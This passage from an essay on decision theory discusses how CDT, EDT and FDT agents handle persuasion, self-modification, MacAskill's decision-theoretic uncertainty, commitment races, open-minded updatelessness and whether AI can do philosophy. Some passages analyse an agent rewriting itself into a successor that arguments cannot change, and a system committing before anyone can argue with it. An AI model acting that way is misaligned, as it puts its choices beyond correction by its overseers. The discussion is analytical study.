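The agent could protect its theory without avoiding the argument, by building a successor whose choices no longer depend on its beliefs about rationality. That successor could read Yudkowsky and Soares, agree with them, and still take both boxes in Newcomb problems where the prediction was made before it was built. In effect, its decision theory would be part of its code, which a change in its beliefs would not alter.

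People cannot edit themselves so precisely. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet many predictors, and has no drug or other means of binding herself, may find that her best option is to read the case for FDT and hope to be convinced. Her own theory then recommends exposing herself to arguments against it. Self-modification and philosophical revision remain distinct even in this case, which best fits the claim that they are the same process. She reads the arguments because she expects to benefit from being convinced, but if they convince her, it is because of the reasons they give.

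The agent should accept a thousand-dollar loss and listen if the same conversation would teach it anything else worth more than that, or if writing the exception would cost more. Other old predictions can make listening far more expensive. In Retro Blackmail, becoming convinced of FDT would have the same effect as the patch that makes the agent refuse to pay. The agent was willing to pay $49 million to prevent the patch, so it should be willing to pay as much to avoid the argument.

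It is odd, though, for an agent to expect an argument to convince it and not already be in doubt. If it thinks the argument is sound, it has a reason to accept the conclusion now. It can consistently refuse to listen if it thinks the argument is a fallacy that would change its mind the way a drug might, or if it doesn't care whether R_CDT is true. But an agent that merely suspects the argument might be sound has to act while unsure which theory is correct.

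MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe someone in that position in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. She faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box. A time machine has delivered a book from the year 10,000, when people have found the correct decision theory and arguments for it that convince everyone. The book discusses her exact problem. It costs $5, and she will forget its contents as soon as she chooses.

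Neither theory recommends buying the book, since paying $5 and then taking both boxes is worse than just taking both according to CDT, and paying $5 and then taking one box is worse than just taking one according to EDT. Yet with up to ten lives at stake, it seems reckless not to spend the $5. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that there must be some sense of "ought" that takes account of a person's uncertainty about decision theory.

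An agent that judged everything by CDT should refuse the book even as a gift. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the book argues for one-boxing. Reading it then has an expected loss of 0.3 lives, because a convinced reader leaves a dose behind. Whether refusing looks sensible or dogmatic depends on whether the agent has any doubt about CDT that the book could resolve.

### Acting on a theory one doubts

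MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that decision theory should take this kind of doubt into account. One way to do so is to score each act by both theories and weight the scores by the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in each theory:

score of an act = P(EDT) × its expected value under EDT + P(CDT) × its expected value under CDT

The theories value outcomes in the same way and differ only in the probabilities they use, so their scores can be added.

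In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, EDT favours taking one box by $979,000, and CDT favours taking both by $1,000. The agent should therefore take one box if its credence in EDT is above about 0.102%. Someone who is 99.9% sure of CDT and gives the rest of her credence to EDT should still take both boxes, but someone who is 99.8% sure should take one.

Weighing the theories in this way would also change which successor the agent chose. The exception for an old prediction is worth $1,000 under CDT and costs $979,000 under EDT if the agent has not looked inside the box. The agent should therefore leave out the exception once its credence in EDT passes the same 0.102%. It then has no motive for refusing to listen, since it was refusing only to keep the exception.

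The main evidence for the proposal is that intuitions about Newcomb's problem change with the stakes. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would not risk a million lives for gum, so they would take one box. Now suppose the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Taking both boxes now seems right. EDT recommends one-boxing in each case if the predictor is never wrong, and CDT recommends two-boxing in each. Only someone who gives weight to both theories would choose differently in the two cases. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT.

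The second case has a simpler explanation. A reader of *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill's early summary of the proposal, suggested that people cannot believe in a perfect predictor. If there is any realistic chance of an error, EDT also recommends taking both boxes, because one-boxing risks a million lives for some gum. MacAskill replied that he would have the same intuition if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. But EDT would still recommend both boxes in that version if the predictor was wrong more than about 0.5% of the time, and many people may find it hard to imagine a predictor more reliable than that.

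The proposal also leads to a regress. An agent that is unsure about EDT and CDT should presumably also be unsure how to weigh them. A rival view is that the agent should follow the theory it finds most credible, and it would need a third-level theory to weigh that view against MacAskill's. MacAskill argued in his early summary that the regress is harmless, but in the later paper he and his colleagues call it a major challenge and assume that somebody can solve it.

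*The Evidentialist's Wager* extends the idea. In the version with the cure, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing saves an expected 9.9 lives under EDT and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life. Someone with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT should therefore take both boxes, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. For one-boxing to come out ahead, the stakes under EDT would have to be more than 11.25 times as high.

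An altruist has a reason to think that more is at stake under EDT than under CDT. Many people and other beings may face similar choices over the whole future, and some of them probably reason as she does. Under EDT, her taking one box is evidence that they will too, so the lives they would save count in favour of taking it. Under CDT, those lives don't count because she does not influence the other agents' choices. If her choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by only one percentage point, 1,025 such agents are enough that she should act on EDT even while 99% sure that it is false.

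MacAskill and colleagues say that the same reasoning works for FDT, because FDT also counts some correlations that CDT ignores. The reasoning does not work for someone who wants the benefits only for herself, since she gains nothing from what distant agents receive. It could also fail if about as many agents tend to do the opposite of what she does as choose the same, because the two groups would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues think that those who do the opposite are probably outnumbered, because people generally have no special reason to expect others to choose the opposite. Agents who choose as she does can also lower the stakes under EDT if their aims conflict with hers. In the paper's example, an evil twin always makes the same choice as she does but gives his winnings to a charity that undoes the work of hers.

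In an infinite universe, some ways of comparing infinite amounts of value make the argument work for any credence in EDT above zero, since the stakes under EDT grow without limit as one counts larger regions of space. This should make us suspicious of the method, because a theory that hardly anybody believes could determine an agent's choices just by having large enough stakes. MacAskill answered a similar worry by saying that those who want to bound such stakes should do so at every level. But a bound might also stop the distant agents from outweighing a 99% credence in CDT.

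If the method works, an argument can change an agent's behaviour without changing which theory it thinks is most likely true. MacAskill's early summary used the method to defend a causal approach. If a little credence in EDT is enough to explain why people agree with EDT about certain cases, those cases give less reason to believe EDT. Someone could accept both this defence of CDT and the Wager, and so act as EDT recommends while growing more confident in CDT. An observer who saw her take one box would be wrong to conclude that she had come to favour EDT.

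None of this would persuade an agent that has CDT fixed in its code. By that agent's standard, starting to weigh EDT would cost $1,000 on each prediction already made and bring no benefit that Son-of-CDT wouldn't. The Wager is meant for agents that already have some doubt about CDT and are willing to act on it.

### Which comes first

An agent that can rewrite itself and can also be persuaded to change its decision theory has to choose whether to rewrite itself before or after considering the arguments. Suppose an agent following CDT gains the power to rewrite itself on a Monday. It can rewrite itself as Son-of-CDT at once, or it can think about decision theory until Friday and then decide what to become. Three predictors model its reasoning, one on the Sunday before, one on Wednesday and one on the following Monday. Each is right 99% of the time and presents its boxes a month later.

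| Prediction | Rewrites on Monday | Thinks first, convinced of FDT | Thinks first, not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Wednesday | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Following Monday | One box | One box | One box |
| Average total winnings | $1,991,000 | $2,970,000 | $1,012,000 |

The unconvinced agent does worst because it doesn't become Son-of-CDT until Friday, which is too late to influence Wednesday's prediction. Judging by the averages, an agent should think first if there is more than a 50% chance that it will be convinced. CDT recommends rewriting on Monday whatever that chance is. Sunday's boxes are already settled, so according to CDT the agent loses $1,000 by thinking first if it is convinced, and $979,000 if it is not.

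A third plan combines the two. On Monday the agent could become Son-of-CDT but include a clause that lets it switch to FDT if its reasoning leads there. If the agent has a 10% chance of being convinced, the clause's expected cost under CDT is only $100, 10% of the $1,000 it would give up on Sunday's boxes. An agent that judged strictly by CDT would leave the clause out, but one with even a little doubt about CDT should include it.

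Pressure from rivals makes the first plan more tempting. In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, provided the other has not done the same. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care about consequences have a similar incentive to commit themselves before they have learned and thought as much as they should. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each gains by committing first. A system in such a race might settle its decision theory almost as soon as it can, leaving the philosophical questions until afterwards.

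### Binding oneself with an open mind

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), look for a way to commit early without being stuck with early mistakes. They start from updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best at the outset. Such an agent may later think of a possibility it had never considered, rather than one it had considered unlikely, as when a player discovers a rule of a board game halfway through.

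A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it should have started with if it had thought of the new possibility, then follows the policy that would have been best given those. Because it still judges policies from that starting point, seeing a rival's move does not by itself make it give in.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, but can perfectly foresee how she will respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever the predictor does, since a predictor who foresees this will swerve. Then the predictor drives straight at her. It now occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

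Suppose she decides that she should have assigned a probability of 50% to meeting a crazy predictor. A policy of never swerving then has an expected payoff of −5, because she would crash half the time. A policy of swerving when the predictor doesn't has an expected payoff of −1, so she swerves. If she decided on 5% instead, never swerving would have an expected payoff of −0.5, and she would drive on as a closed-minded agent would. The two policies are equally good at 10%.

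A sane predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, he can drive straight at her to make her think of them. She then gets −1 against an opponent who would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues also define a version that avoids this exploitation by going back to the old plan whenever revising it would reward the opponent. But that version drives on even when Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of a crash. They show that in general no agent can both follow the policy it now thinks would have been best and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer the exploitable version.

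Arguments about decision theory can be used in the same way. An agent that has committed to refusing blackmail but remains open to argument could receive a threat along with the essay in which Schwarz calls it insane to refuse to pay $1 to avoid ruin. If the essay would convince the agent, a blackmailer can profit by threatening it. The agent could protect itself by ignoring any argument that an opponent would profit from, but some of those arguments may be sound.

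This kind of open-mindedness does not by itself make the agent's decision theory revisable. Macé and colleagues let the agent revise its probabilities about the world, but leave open whether it evaluates policies with EDT or FDT. An agent that used EDT would still use it no matter what it learned about the world. They do suggest that an agent should be able to revisit a commitment when it finds better principles for setting its initial probabilities. To make the decision theory itself revisable, someone would have to extend this idea to the agent's criterion of rightness.

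The agent might also decide to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues list three reasons: open-mindedness may take more computation, others may find a closed-minded agent easier to predict and so take its commitments more seriously, or the agent may expect openness to lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. The third closely resembles the CDT agent's reason for not listening. A CDT agent that sees that further thought would lead it to adopt FDT could accept the general case for open-mindedness and still refuse to consider this one change.

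One critic of updatelessness thinks the approach manages the underlying conflict without removing it. An agent gains from binding itself early but also from learning first, and the world is too complicated for its initial probabilities to cover everything that matters. Open-mindedness offers partial commitments, some firmer than others. A more optimistic participant in the discussion suggested designing agents so that no information can hurt them, for example by rewarding others for cooperating, which would make it safe for agents to think about one another. The critic answered that only a completely updateless agent could be safe from all information, and that complete updatelessness brings back the original problem. But the critic accepted that many topics might be safe to think about in practice, which may be all most agents need.

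*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) defends the approach with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor asks for money repeatedly after a single coin toss. The disagreement is partly about what a solution has to achieve. Open-mindedness looks promising as a way for agents to avoid their worst early commitments, but much less promising as a guarantee that they will accept every good argument and reject every bad one.

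### Leaving the question to a machine

If people cannot settle which decision theory is correct, they might build an AI system to work it out. Dai would prefer this if the system could do good philosophy. The system would have to hold its decision theory as a belief and do its thinking before it rewrote itself. Even that might not be safe, because the system could lose by thinking about the wrong thing while it is still looking for the right theory. In Dai's example, it loses by simulating a rival for too long.

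To illustrate his doubt about such plans, Yudkowsky asked readers in 2012 to imagine someone who claims to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of computing time. The claim is hard to believe because, in his view, the hard part of philosophy is finding the method, not running it.

Dai asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a single procedure could solve every philosophical problem. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely, but added that non-scientists might once have said the same about empirical questions, and that problems tend to look more complicated than their solutions. Dai was less hopeful, because each step forward seemed to uncover more problems and nobody had a good way to check that it was a step forward. He did not see how people could solve all the relevant problems themselves before somebody built a highly capable AI.

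Dai later defended nearly the opposite view of why philosophy is hard. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he suggests that philosophy may be a completely general but extremely slow way of solving problems. He compares it to a computer that can keep changing its answer and may eventually settle on the right one, though an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. Mathematicians can usually end a dispute with a proof, whereas philosophers may need any number of further rounds of argument. If he is right, a lot of computing power could help, even though nobody fully understands the method.

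This suggests a partial answer to Yudkowsky, which is that people might be able to copy a procedure they cannot specify. Dai considers giving a group of excellent philosophers and AI researchers a safe place to work with no time limit, or simulating such people, and having AI systems rely on their conclusions. The copy would keep whatever is good about human reasoning without anyone having to specify it. It would also keep the starting intuitions of the people copied, so a group of academic decision theorists might well reach different conclusions from a group recruited on LessWrong.

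Dai thinks training a system to imitate philosophers is riskier. He divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both based on what one has already considered. Developers might be able to train a system to evaluate arguments, but there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and the third part happens in people's heads and can't be recorded. A system that had learned only to evaluate might search for the highest-scoring argument and find one that merely looked good.

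One reader of the essay suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning. If the models kept agreeing with one another and with held-out examples of careful human reasoning, people could gradually come to trust them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had yet thought to test. For example, someone who had never thought of decision problems involving a predictor could test a system on thousands of ordinary choices and find no difference between CDT and its rivals.

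Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) and thinks it reasonably likely that AI systems can learn to do philosophy well, but accepts that the greatest difficulty is that people usually cannot verify philosophical answers. A discussion published by Forethought considers the related danger that people will select against moral reasoning that seems weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. The same could happen with decision theory. If a system concluded that one should take the box with the bomb in it, most developers would treat the conclusion as a fault and train it away, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

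Yudkowsky also argued in 2018 that people should study decision theory even if they plan to build something simple. In his analogy, programmers who write a basic sorting program should understand the next most sophisticated one so that they know what they are giving up. Someone who builds a limited system on CDT should likewise understand FDT well enough to see which kinds of thinking the system must avoid. No one needs to have found the correct theory for this, but the builders do need to know that a system that can rewrite itself may do so before anyone can argue with it.
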